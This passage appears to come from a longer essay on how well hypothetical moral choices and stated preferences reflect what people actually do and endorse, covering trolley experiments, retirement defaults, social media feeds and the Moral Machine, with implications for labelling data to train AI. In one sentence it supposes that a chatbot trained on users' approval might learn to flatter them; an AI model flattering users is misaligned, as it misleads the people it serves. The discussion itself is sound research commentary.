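Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, reply that the two cases differ in kind. The mice were in the room and about to suffer, while the children were on another continent, would eat weeks later, and stood to lose a meal they would not have had without the experiment. Any of these differences could matter, as could the difference between mice and children. No experiment has varied them one at a time, so there is no standard correction for hypothetical moral choices. For a new question, nobody can predict even the direction in which real choices will differ from hypothetical ones.

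The difference between imagined and real choices affects any method that turns shares into scores. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the 73% of Chinese participants who imagined clicking the switch correspond to a score advantage of about 1.0 for clicking, while the 49% who really clicked correspond to an advantage of almost zero. With the mice, the advantage for pressing is about 0.7 in the imagined choices and 1.7 in the real ones. If real choices are the right standard, a system trained on imagined ones would score redirecting harm too high in the first case and too low in the second.

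Virtual reality can make a dilemma feel real without harming anyone. According to Bostyn and colleagues, several studies found that people sacrificed the one more often in a simulated scene than in a written description, a shift in the same direction as in the experiment with mice. But nobody had checked whether choices in a headset match choices with real consequences. A simulated victim cannot suffer, so these choices are still hypothetical, though more vivid. The shift in people's answers fits FeldmanHall and colleagues' finding that detail alone can change them.

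### Does one person's answer predict that person's act?

If 84% of students press the button, always guessing "press" will be right 84% of the time. Hypothetical answers help predict what individual students do only if guesses based on them are right more often than that.

One to two weeks before seeing the mice, the 192 students had rated ten written dilemmas, saying on a five-point scale how appropriate it would be to harm one person to save more. Bostyn and colleagues found that these ratings did not significantly predict whether the students pressed the button. In their estimate, each extra point on the scale multiplied the odds of pressing (the chance of pressing divided by the chance of not pressing) by 1.35, which would take a student from an 84% chance of pressing to about 88%. Among the students who only imagined the mice, each point multiplied the odds by 2.14, enough to go from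 66% to about 81%, and this effect was significant.

They concluded from this that hypothetical dilemmas are of little use for predicting behaviour. However, students whose ratings showed more approval of sacrificing one person pressed the button sooner, doubted themselves less and felt less uncomfortable when they faced the real choice. Several personality measures that often correlate with answers to written dilemmas, such as psychopathic traits and a liking for hard thinking, did not predict who pressed the button.

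The conclusion drew four published commentaries. The most damaging criticism was that finding a significant result in the hypothetical group but not in the real group doesn't show that the two results differ. Bostyn and colleagues' published figures imply a 95% range for the odds ratio of roughly 0.7 to 2.7 in the real group and 1.1 to 4.3 in the hypothetical group. The ranges overlap so much that the true link could easily be the same in both. When critics pooled the data from all 275 students and tested the difference directly, it was not significant.

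Bostyn and Roets accept this, and add that the test had less than a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference if there was one. They still regard the data from the real group as good evidence that there was no link in that group, because they calculate that those data had a 97% chance of revealing a link as strong as the one in the hypothetical group. That figure looks too high. Given how uncertain the estimate for the real group turned out to be, the chance was probably a little better than even.

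Both sides also reported Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. The critics reported 3.47 in favour of no difference between the groups, which is moderate evidence. Bostyn and Roets replied with 5.11 in favour of a stronger link in the hypothetical group, and inferred that such a difference is about one and a half times as credible as no difference. But the two figures don't seem to be comparable. If the analysis starts by treating positive and negative differences as equally likely, as their original one did, positive differences already have half the initial weight, and no data can more than double it. So 5.11 can only be the odds of a positive difference against a negative one. On the same scale as 3.47, the support for a positive difference is about 1.7, so the data favour no difference over a positive one by about two to one. As Bostyn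 and Roets say themselves, neither figure is strong enough to settle the question.

Plunkett and Greene (2019) objected to how the study scored the ratings. The students had rated two options in each dilemma, harming the one and standing by, but Bostyn and colleagues' main result used only the first rating. Since the real choice was between pressing and not pressing, the natural predictor is the difference between the two ratings. With that predictor, the odds ratio is 1.56, which just misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.077). The Bayes factor for "no link" falls from 5.61 to 0.95, which is no evidence either way.

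Bostyn and Roets reply that subtraction loses information, since a student who approves of both options gets the same score as one who condemns both. That objection is fair in a study of how moral thinking works, but it matters less for predicting a choice, because both students are torn and the forecast should be the same for each. Either way, a finding that depends this much on the scoring can't show whether hypothetical answers predict acts.

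No student in the study both said what they would do about the mice and faced the real choice. The students who faced the cages had earlier rated hypothetical dilemmas about killing people, while a separate group only said what they would do about the mice. The study therefore tested whether a general willingness to sacrifice one for many carries over to a new situation. It left open the more relevant question of whether a student who says "I would press that button" goes on to press it.

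### Evidence from people and payoffs

Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues later ran a much larger experiment with human victims. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025) reports two studies with 794 participants in all, and Bostyn describes the procedure in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*. Participants first answered traditional dilemmas, including one about a general who could bomb a terrorist hideout next to a kindergarten. Two weeks later they entered a room where three people sat with electrodes on their wrists. Two of the three would get a painful shock unless the participant walked up to the third, looked them in the eye and pressed a button on that person's shoulder, which redirected the shock to them. The three were working with the experimenters, but this time the shocks were real.

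The hypothetical answers did predict the acts. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* calls the link moderate, but Bostyn himself calls it "only very modest", so it is safer to assume the link is weak. Still, this study is better evidence than the mouse study, because its sample was about four times as large and participants could see their victims. Moving participants closer to the victims made no significant difference to their choices, and neither did changing the victims' sex.

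As with the mice, the written dilemmas were about different things from the real one. Someone can consistently think it wrong to bomb a kindergarten but acceptable to give one volunteer a brief shock to spare two others. A modest link between answers to such different questions doesn't rule out a much closer link between what people say they would do in a dilemma and what they do when they face that same dilemma.

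Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, tested whether people's hypothetical answers predict their real choices years later. He re-recruited 301 of the people who had answered six hypothetical trolley dilemmas online four to five years earlier. The new dilemmas had bags of money on the tracks instead of people. Each bag was another participant's $1 bonus, and pulling the lever destroyed the bags on the side track instead of those on the main one. The people deciding could not lose their own bonus. They faced 15 versions, knowing that the researcher would pick some participants at random and carry out a decision for real.

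Dickinson sorted people by their choices and tested whether the old category predicted the new one.

| What the person did in the earlier hypothetical dilemmas | Increase in the chance of doing the same with real money | One-tailed p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Always kept the loss as small as possible | 13 points | 0.003 |
| The same, counting only dilemmas with someone on both tracks | 7 points | 0.058 |
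| At least once failed to pull the lever when pulling would reduce the loss | 18 points | 0.035 |
| At least once pulled it when pulling did not reduce the loss | 13 points | 0.072 |
| At least once pulled it when pulling increased the loss | 5 points | not significant |

All five links point in the expected direction, and two pass the usual 5% threshold. That is respectable given the long gap between the two sets of questions and the change from lives to dollars. But both clear results have weaknesses. The 18-point difference depends on roughly fourteen people, because only about one person in twenty ever failed to pull the lever when pulling would have reduced the loss. The strongest result includes versions with nothing on one track, where keeping the loss small requires no sacrifice. In the true sacrificial dilemmas, with someone on each track, the link is about half as large and falls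 just short of the threshold.

Differences in how carefully people read could explain some of the consistency. A person who leaves five bags to be destroyed when the side track is empty may be callous, but may equally have misread the picture, and people who skim one form tend to skim the next. Dickinson did find that high scorers on a six-question test of reflective thinking made fewer of these choices. But his estimates adjust for those scores, so differences in carefulness are unlikely to explain all of the consistency.

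The stakes were also tiny, and about 80% of the participants came from the top and bottom quarters of a scale from "dark" to "light" personality traits, which may make people look more predictable than they are. But the change of topic and the four-year gap would both weaken any link between hypothetical choices and actions. Together with the results from the 794 people in Ghent, these findings indicate that hypothetical moral choices predict actions somewhat, but not nearly well enough to forecast what a particular person will do.

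### Judging an action and predicting one's own

In the mouse study's ten dilemmas, participants judged how appropriate an action would be, whereas the hypothetical mouse question was "Would you press the button?" A person can sensibly answer yes to one kind of question and no to the other.

Colman and colleagues describe another of their experiments with the orphans' meals, published in 2015, which shows how much people's moral judgements can differ from their actions. In one version, participants could click a switch to move the loss from five children to one. In the other, they had to drag a photograph of the single child into its path, like pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley. Significantly more people judged the action permissible with the switch, but the number who took it did not differ significantly between the versions. People's judgements of what was right were nonetheless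 related to what they did.

Much of the argument over the mouse study was about whether dilemmas are meant to predict behaviour or to study judgement. Plunkett and Greene hold that critics have misunderstood the purpose of trolley problems, which psychologists use to find out why nearly everyone reacts differently to the switch and the footbridge. On this view, complaining that trolley answers don't predict behaviour is like complaining that an optical illusion doesn't measure eyesight. Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) also rejected the idea that the answers tell us little. By Bostyn and Roets's account, they argued that few people ever face a trolley-like choice, but everyone judges those who do. Bostyn and Roets answer that such choices are more common than that, since every white lie involves doing a small wrong for a greater good, but they agree that judgements are worth studying for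 their own sake.

Whether people do what they say they would do matters directly for annotation, because annotators judge a model's answers without having to act on them. If the aim is to learn which answers people approve of, it matters little that annotators might act differently themselves. It matters more when a label is used as a prediction, for instance that users would rather hear a blunt warning than a soothing one. An annotator who approves of blunt warnings may not want one when her own savings are at stake.

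### What the form leaves out

In the human-shock experiment, participants watched the volunteers receive the shocks and then faced the same choice again. About a third switched. Bostyn says that knowing a person's first decision did not help the researchers predict the second.

Two-thirds of people can repeat a moral choice even when their first choice doesn't help predict their second, if one option is much more popular in both rounds. Suppose 79% shocked the one person each time (or 79% refused each time), with no connection between an individual's two choices. Then 33% would switch by chance alone, and guessing "the same again" would be right for the other 67%.

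Most of those who switched did so to share the pain fairly. One participant said, "I consciously decided to do the opposite of what I had done before." The numbers on each side were the same as before, but some of the volunteers had now suffered and others had not. A researcher who looked only at the numbers would call the switch inconsistent, but these participants were applying a principle that no single question could have revealed.

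Other reasons depended on details that a standard dilemma doesn't mention. Some participants thought that pain is easier to bear in company, so they spared the volunteer who was sitting alone. Others didn't want to choose the victim, and left it to fate. A questionnaire could include such details, as FeldmanHall and colleagues' second study did, but the researcher would first have to know which ones matter. In Ghent, the participants mentioned these details only after they had been in the room.

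The kidney survey has the same gap. It describes two patients and one organ, but gives respondents no earlier decisions to consider. A real committee that gave last month's kidney to a parent of four might feel that this month's should go to whoever has waited longest, and its members could make both decisions on the same principle.

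## When words and deeds differ, which is closer to what people endorse?

Economists have traditionally trusted deeds over words. Someone who pays $20 for a juicer gives up whatever else the money would buy, so she has good reason to find out what she is getting and compare it with the alternatives. If she then buys it, she presumably values it more than the $20. Someone who only says in a survey that she would buy the juicer gives up no money, so she has less reason to look into it first.

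Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, separate two things that this argument treats as one. Revealed preferences are the tastes that would make sense of what a person did, while normative preferences represent her actual interests. When a child picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla, there is no need to distinguish them. They are more likely to differ when people accept a default, face complicated options, have little experience of the results, are the target of marketing, or have to weigh the present against the future. (Normative preferences concern the chooser's own interests, so they are narrower than considered views, which can also be about strangers who need a kidney.)

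### Costly choices that people may not endorse

The argument that deeds are better evidence because people bear their consequences assumes that the person actually made a choice. Beshears and colleagues describe four US companies that changed how employees joined the retirement savings plan. When employees had to sign up, between 25% and 43% were members six months after being hired. When the companies enrolled everyone who didn't opt out, 86% to 96% were. Retirement savings matter a great deal to most people, yet for at least half the staff, membership depended on which option required no paperwork. In a firm that made new employees say yes or no, enrolment was between these two levels, slightly closer to the higher one.

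The argument also depends on people wanting the same thing when they plan as when they act. Beshears and colleagues give an example in which they don't. A task takes 4 units of effort and later brings 6 units of benefit, and the person counts anything that isn't immediate at half its value. In advance, the effort counts as 2 and the benefit as 3, so she plans to do the task. When the day comes, the effort counts as 4 and the benefit still counts as 3, so she puts it off. At one company, two-thirds of the employees surveyed said they were saving too little. A third of those planned to save more within two months, but almost none did.

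People will also pay to be held to a plan, which is evidence against the objection that the plans were just talk. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults, some of whom could set daily time limits on their social media apps. Nobody paid them to use the limits, but 89% did, and their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. Using the apps and paying to limit that use are both choices with real consequences, and here they conflict. The payment supports what people say about using their phones too much.

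Habit makes the time people spend even harder to interpret. Allcott and colleagues paid another group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use, and six weeks after the payments stopped, these people were still using social media for 12 minutes a day less than the others. Current use is therefore partly a result of past use. Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to the experiment and estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of use. People would apparently keep the rest, and about 42% of participants did not want to change how long they spent on their phones. The surveys also guided people through setting limits that matched their stated ideal, so fewer would probably have set such limits unprompted.

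Finally, people may pay for something other than what they seem to be buying. In *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2009) left flyers on some doorknobs announcing when a fundraiser would visit. The flyer reduced the share of households that opened the door by 10% to 25%. When it included a "Do Not Disturb" box to tick, giving fell by 30%, mostly through the loss of donations under $10. Some of the donors who weren't offered the box were evidently paying to avoid saying no, which the researchers estimate felt as bad as losing $3.50 when the charity was in-state. But avoiding the fundraiser doesn't show what people would endorse either, because someone can do so and still think, on reflection, that she ought to give more.

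### A user with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models an online platform that learns about its users only from what they do. The paper introduces the model with the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. Her host could conclude that she loves them and refill the bowl, while she hopes someone will take it away.

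In the model, the user has an impulsive self and a deliberate self. If a post appeals to the impulsive self, the user automatically goes on to the next one. Otherwise, the deliberate self decides whether to stay. The deliberate self also decides whether to open the app, knowing how hard it may be to leave.

Let v be the average value of a post to the deliberate self while she is still interested, and W the value of spending the time on something else. After each post, her interest continues with probability q. Each post hooks the impulsive self with probability p. If she opens the app, the expected number of posts she views, T, and her expected net benefit, S, are

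T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the posts she wanted to see. The second covers those she views after she would rather have left. Suppose that v is 1.2 and W is 1:

| Feed | p | q | Posts viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 9/10 | 10 | 2.0 |
| More compulsive | 1/2 | 9/10 | 11 | 1.0 |
| More compulsive still | 2/3 | 9/10 | 12 | 0 |
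| Interesting for longer | 0 | 11/12 | 12 | 2.4 |

If p rises above two-thirds, the deliberate self expects a loss and stops opening the app, so viewing drops suddenly to zero. As a platform makes its feed more compulsive, viewing therefore peaks just before that point, where the user is no better off than if she had never opened the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this also happens when the more compulsive posts are somewhat better. When the platform can only improve quality, longer sessions do mean happier users. But session length can't be used to tell which kind of change has occurred, since the last two feeds in the table both get 12 views.

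The platform in this model tries only to benefit its users, but fails because it assumes that they want whatever they do. A chatbot trained on its users' approval might learn to flatter them for the same reason. But the model simply assumes that the deliberate self's preferences are the person's real ones. A woman whose plans leave no room for an idle evening might decide on reflection that the plans are too strict. The model is more useful for showing that some acts are better evidence than others of what people would endorse. In the model, opening the app is always a deliberate decision, but continuing to scroll may not be.

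### What people click on and what they ask for

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) directly compares what Twitter users do with what they say they want. Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by how likely the user was to engage with them, for example by replying or lingering. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of them, plus the ten newest from accounts they followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

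Milli and colleagues report that Twitter users liked the algorithm's tweets slightly better overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked its political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Of the political tweets the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility to the author's political opponents, compared with 52% and 38% of those in the chronological feed. Yet Twitter's experiments had shown that the algorithm makes people spend more time on the site.

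Participants judged about twenty tweets at a sitting, answering yes or no straight after reading each one, so their answers were hardly considered views. But a longer field experiment points the same way. Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month comparison that included a feed designed to reduce the influence of extreme and very frequent posters. With this feed, people saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform just as much.

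Speed may be part of the reason behaviour is misleading. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) asked 981 people to choose four films recommended by strangers, whose randomly assigned names suggested their race and sex. Participants expected a link to watch one of their choices, so the choices were real, though minor. Participants with plenty of time were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender seemed to belong to their own group, compared with 3.1 points for those hurried by a countdown. An algorithm trained on the hurried choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than others, compared with about one place for an algorithm trained on the unhurried choices.

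In a second experiment with 753 white men, though, the preference was 0.5 points in the hurried group and 0.8 in the other, and neither was statistically significant. The algorithm trained on hurried choices was still more biased, but only the first experiment provides evidence that haste makes people's own choices more biased.

Agan and colleagues then examined Facebook. They had 662 American users rate how much they wanted to see posts in their News Feed. Among posts with similar ratings, those from friends of the user's own race appeared 1.19 places higher. The researchers detected no bias in Facebook's suggestions of new friends, and users said they thought more carefully about choosing friends. The results were similar in India, where the study compared Hindus and Muslims. The News Feed and friend-suggestion algorithms differ in many other ways, so this is only suggestive evidence that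 the speed of users' choices explains the difference in bias.

The study also compared ratings with behaviour for 104 of the American users. People of the user's own race had written 44.7% of the ten posts that users most wanted to see, but 59.9% of the last ten that users had reacted to or commented on. Users gave their ratings to an interviewer on a video call, so they might have hidden a bias. But they didn't know that the study was about race, and none of the 50 who were asked guessed it. Hiding a bias would also have meant keeping track of their ratings for each group across dozens of posts.

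### When statements are the worse guide

In other settings too, people can say things without having to act on them, and the most respectable answer is often the easiest to give. An employee who says she ought to save more may believe it, or may be saying what a prudent person is supposed to say. If she leaves her savings rate alone, she may be procrastinating, or she may have looked at her rent and decided that she can't afford to save more, in which case her choice is better informed than her statement.

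Milli and colleagues' results are also a reason for caution about stated preferences. They built a third feed from the ten tweets that each person said they most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the opponents stayed about the same. Some readers might stand by that preference after a week's thought and others might be ashamed of it, but we can't tell which from their ratings.

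People can also learn from real stakes what they failed to imagine. In the shock experiments, some participants discovered what mattered to them only when they were in the room with the victims. People can learn from consequences too. Beshears and colleagues report that new credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and that paying a fee cuts the chance of paying it again the next month by a third. The early fees reflect inexperience more than a willingness to pay $30 for the convenience of paying late, so what people do after several years is much better evidence of what they want.

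Beshears and colleagues conclude that economists should give people's statements some weight without taking them at face value. For example, statements can help economists judge how far to trust a choice. In an experiment on index funds, which are nearly identical apart from their fees, people who chose low-fee funds were more confident in their choice than people who chose high-fee ones.

### Approving of a car and buying one

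Two statements by the same person can conflict as sharply as a statement and an act. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) ran six online surveys in the United States about self-driving cars. In the first, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, people imagined riding with someone else, such as a family member. They still leaned towards calling the sacrifice moral, but their median stated likelihood of buying a car that would make it was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that always protected its passengers.

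Nobody in these surveys bought a car or risked a life, so both answers were hypothetical and hypothetical bias can't explain the gap between them. People answered as citizens when they judged what was moral, and as customers and parents when they thought about buying. A manufacturer that asked only one of these questions would build either a car that few people say they would buy or one that most people consider the less moral design.

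One explanation is that people would accept the sacrifice if everyone else did, but don't want to be the only ones making it, so a law would give them what they want. Yet average support for enforcing the sacrifice by law was below the midpoint of the scale, and the median likelihood of buying was 21 for a car regulated this way and 59 for an unregulated one. Some people may think an act can be admirable without being compulsory. Others may simply want an exception for their own families. On reflection, a mother might decide that her answer about buying was selfish, or that morality allows her to put her child first. Until she has compared her answers about buying and about morality, neither has a better claim to be her considered view.

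A study can also change participants' role on purpose. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied 20 young adults who said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with low-quality posts. To reduce the temptation to look good, they had participants put together a news feed for a fictional person. The participants chose more reliable sources and found the result more satisfying than a feed built to maximise engagement. But people may be more high-minded about a stranger's reading than about their own, so the feeds don't show what the participants would want to read themselves.

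### Matching the evidence to the question

Actions are better evidence than words when people have made the same choice many times, live with the results themselves and learn of them quickly. If someone owns a juicer for a year and replaces it when it breaks, that is more reliable evidence that they value having one than a survey answer would be. It also helps if nobody is watching and if doing nothing is no easier than choosing.

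For quick and habitual behaviour, such as scrolling, asking people what they want is better than inferring it from what they do, especially when someone else has designed the options to hold their attention. The questions should be about particular items, because nearly everyone will say they value accuracy in general. People should answer privately and in the role that matters, as readers if the aim is to learn what they want to read, or as citizens if the aim is to set a rule for everyone.

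Choices like the time limits on social media combine some strengths of both, because people pay for them and make them before temptation arrives. They are most useful for conflicts between a person's plans and her impulses, and less useful for moral questions about other people. If the woman on the hospital committee ticks B on the form and gives the real kidney to A, the best way to find out which choice she endorses is to ask her later, away from the committee, what changed her mind and whether she would do the same again.

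Sometimes the evidence will still conflict. Beshears and colleagues think that governments should then leave people to choose for themselves, and offer advice only when several measures of what people want agree. A company that trains a chatbot can't hold back as easily, because the chatbot has to give the woman with the bakery plan some reply.

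## How much does the answer depend on how the question is put?

What people say they prefer depends partly on which options they are given, how those options are worded, and whether they see them side by side. Self-driving cars are a good test case because two teams asked the public about the same life-and-death decisions in different ways and got answers that are hard to reconcile.

### From 40 million choices to nine weights

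The Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016, showed visitors a drawing of a driverless car whose brakes had failed. One group would die if the car stayed on course and another if it swerved, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports almost 40 million of these decisions, made by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

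Each session had 13 accidents. One was completely random. The other twelve tested six features of the victims, two accidents per feature: species (humans or pets), number, age, gender, fitness and social status. All twelve also varied at random whether sparing a group required a swerve, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

We can't tell from a single decision why someone made it. Someone who spares a girl crossing legally and lets a jaywalking old woman die may have been thinking of age, the law or both. Conjoint analysis separates the features by comparing many such choices. Because the site set the other features at random, the young group was crossing legally, or inside the car, about as often as the old group. Those influences cancel out, so any remaining difference in how often people spared the young and the old must come from age.

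The weight for age is the share of times people spared the young minus the share of times they spared the old. Awad and colleagues found a weight of 0.49. In a pair that sets young against old, the two shares add up to 100%, so people spared the young about 74.5% of the time and the old about 25.5%. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists all nine weights. Sparing humans over pets has the largest (0.58), followed by sparing more lives (0.51) and sparing the young. Crossing legally and having higher status are both at 0.35. The rest are small: 0.16 for fitness, 0.12 for women over men, 0.10 for pedestrians over passengers and 0.06 for staying on course.

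These weights describe people who chose to visit the site. Most were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college, and only 27% of those who gave their details were women. Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the results as decisive, but they point out that the strong preference for sparing the young conflicts with German ethics rules for automated driving, which forbid distinctions based on personal features such as age. It therefore matters whether people would endorse that preference or whether the format produced it.

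### Letting people decline to rank lives

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) objected that the Moral Machine gave people no way to say that a car should ignore gender, age or status. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain eight general questions about programming cars. One group had to choose, for example, between killing men to save women and killing women to save men. The other group could also choose to treat the lives of men and women equally.

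When people had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% saved women. When they could also choose to treat the two equally, 97.9% did. Bigman and Gray assigned people to the two groups at random, so the figures can be combined even though they come from different people. At least 85.6% of people would both save women if forced to choose and pick equal treatment if allowed to.

Bigman and Gray's forced-choice results match the Moral Machine's in direction but not in size, although the two researchers regard the match as close. A weight of 0.12 means that Moral Machine users spared women about 56% of the time, far below the 87.7% in the forced choice. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these figures give women score advantages of about 0.24 and 1.96. One likely reason for the gap is that other considerations in the Moral Machine, such as who was crossing legally, often outweighed a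 slight preference for sparing women. Nothing competed with that preference in the bare question, so even people who held it very weakly chose to spare women. A large majority in a forced choice can therefore reflect a preference that hardly anyone holds strongly or wants a machine to act on.

The third option in this first study didn't mention killing, which may have made it more attractive. In a second study, with 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray reworded it to say that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still chose it for gender, fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). The exception was the law, where 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed it. Paulo and colleagues give the figures for age and number of lives from the supplementary material:

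| Question | Forced choice: chose the more popular group | Third option: treat equally | Third option, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women or men | 87.7% | 97.9% | 92.6% |
| Children or elderly people | 96.1% | 77.3% | 61.1% |
| More lives or fewer | 99.6% | 39.7% | 17.9% |

In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as the number of lives and whether the car had to swerve. The other's also depended on personal features such as age, gender and status. Most (89.9%) chose the first car.

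This was itself a forced choice, and it bundled several features. Someone who wanted cars to spare children but not to favour the rich had to accept or reject the whole bundle. In the second study, 38.8% wanted cars to save the young, but in the third only about 10% chose the car that took age into account. Both samples came from the same online panel, so many of the people who rejected the bundle would probably make an exception for children.

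In a single crash, a car with no brakes has to hit somebody, so "treat them equally" doesn't answer the question of whom to hit. But a programmer writes a rule for all crashes and can leave gender out of it. People's answers to "Which of these two should die?" therefore don't settle whether they think the car should take gender into account. Bigman and Gray ask what would happen if the Moral Machine had made people choose between black and white victims. The totals might reveal a racial bias, but that wouldn't mean people wanted cars to choose victims by race.

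Researchers often have a practical reason for leaving out a middle option. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) describes a pilot study in which language models could favour themselves, favour others or strike a balance. Every model chose the balance every time, so the researchers could not compare them. They removed that option and asked instead, for example, whether a friend with $100 should keep it all or donate it all. The models' answers then differed, but no model had chosen either extreme when it could choose a balance.

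### The reply, and half a million sliders

Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, agree that the method can affect the results but object to the wording of the third option. A car that treats children and elderly people equally could also be described as one that will "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much worse. Survey researchers call it a framing effect when describing the same options differently changes people's answers. Between Bigman and Gray's first and second studies, the share choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions.

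The change of sample may explain some of that fall. The fall was about 5 points for gender, 16 for age and 22 for the number of lives. Wording seems to have mattered least where people had little reason to favour either side. The finding that people don't want cars to consider gender would probably hold under any fair rewording, but the finding on age might not.

Awad and colleagues add that Moral Machine users who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it and chosen by some other feature, such as keeping the car on course. If millions had done so, the weight for age would have been close to zero. But they would have had to think of a rule and stick to it while looking at a drawing of a child and a pensioner. A weight near zero could also mean either that everyone ignored age or that equal numbers favoured the young and the old.

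The reply describes data that the team had not yet published. After judging 13 hypothetical accidents, users could agree to help the researchers understand their decisions. Those who did saw nine sliders, one for each feature. The age slider, for instance, had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and its midpoint meant treating them alike. Each slider started at a rough estimate of the user's preference, based on those 13 choices. More than 99% of users who saw the page moved at least one slider, which gave the team 585,531 sets of corrected preferences.

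Most of the original findings held after the corrections. Users still strongly favoured humans, larger numbers, the young and people who crossed legally. The Moral Machine had found weak preferences on fitness, gender, swerving, and pedestrians against passengers, and for these the most common slider position was equality. The answers clearly differed only on social status, where people had favoured those of higher status in the accidents but mostly said on the sliders that status should make no difference. Awad and colleagues suspect that these users would be unhappy if a car acted on their choices in the accidents.

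This comes close to testing endorsement, because users see the principle their choices seem to follow and can reject it. That is one step in bringing judgements and principles into agreement, and few other studies have given so many people the chance to take it. But there are several reasons not to treat the final slider positions as considered views.

Many of the users behind the 99% figure may have been correcting the starting estimates rather than changing their minds. Only two of the 13 accidents focused on any one victim feature, so those estimates must often have been poor. The starting positions may also have acted as anchors. Between 190,862 and 581,496 people moved each slider, so for at least one feature about two-thirds left it where it was. As with the default pension plans, they may have agreed with the setting or just not bothered to change it. Awad and colleagues got similar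 results when they counted only the sliders that people had moved, but someone who moves a slider may still stop too close to where it began. Paulo and colleagues suggest that users may also not have wanted to contradict their earlier decisions. Some had also just seen how their choices compared with the average user's.

It is unclear whether the sliders measured what people would endorse. The reply describes them as showing how important each feature should be, but the original paper describes them as showing how important users thought each feature had been in their decisions. A user who understood the task the second way and recognised her own bias would leave the status slider near "higher status", even if she disapproved of that bias. Everyone who used the sliders had also chosen to visit the site, finished a session and volunteered to do more.

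A better version would start the sliders at random positions, ask explicitly what cars should do, and recruit a representative sample. Until someone runs it, the dispute over age remains open, but the gender and status results look fairly reliable because both teams found that most people reject those distinctions when given the option.

Researchers still use the original weights as a standard. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) scores each language model by the distance between its nine weights and the human ones. A model that matched people on eight features but ignored social status would score 0.35, while one that also copied the human bias on status would score a perfect zero. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) also uses the Moral Machine choices as preference data, keeping only people who gave between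 100 and 500 answers. Giving 100 answers takes nearly eight sessions, so these people are even less typical than other Moral Machine users.

### What would "equally" have the car do?

People who choose equal treatment may mean different things by it. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that most of them want impartiality, meaning that personal features should not influence the decision. Impartiality rules out some reasons for hitting the man or the woman, but the car still needs a rule for which way to go, such as staying on course, choosing at random, or alternating between crashes. Staying on course is impartial even though it gives the two people very unequal chances of being hit.

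In one study, 102 people answered questions about a child and an elderly person, a doctor and a homeless person, and a man and a woman. Each question came in three versions, with a different impartial rule as the third option. People chose the rule 76% of the time when it meant staying on course, 67% when it meant choosing at random and 61% when it meant alternating. The type of victim mattered more, with people choosing an impartial rule 90% of the time for gender and 74% for status, but only 41% for age.

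The share of people who wanted cars to ignore age was 77% when the option was worded as "treat equally", 61% when the wording mentioned killing, and 41% when it described what the car would do. The samples differed, so the trend isn't purely an effect of wording. But it suggests that some people choose an option labelled "equal" even though they would reject every rule that could put it into practice. Researchers who add a third option to an "A or B?" question should explain what will happen if people choose it.

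Answers also depend on the role a question gives people. In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021) had participants judge accidents as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. The role strongly affected which action participants preferred. They tended to protect themselves, though less so as more lives were at stake. A further experiment found no sign that a wish to look good had distorted the answers. Moral Machine users judged as outside observers, so their weights may not hold once they are passengers.

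A question with two options can leave out a plan that people would prefer to both. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, took 307 two-option dilemmas and added a compromise and an option that changed the terms of the conflict. Five people judged each dilemma, and they chose one of the added options about 60% of the time. That doesn't make answers to the original questions wrong, since a person may still have to choose between two bad options. But a label for A over B doesn't show whether the annotator admired A or thought both options were poor.

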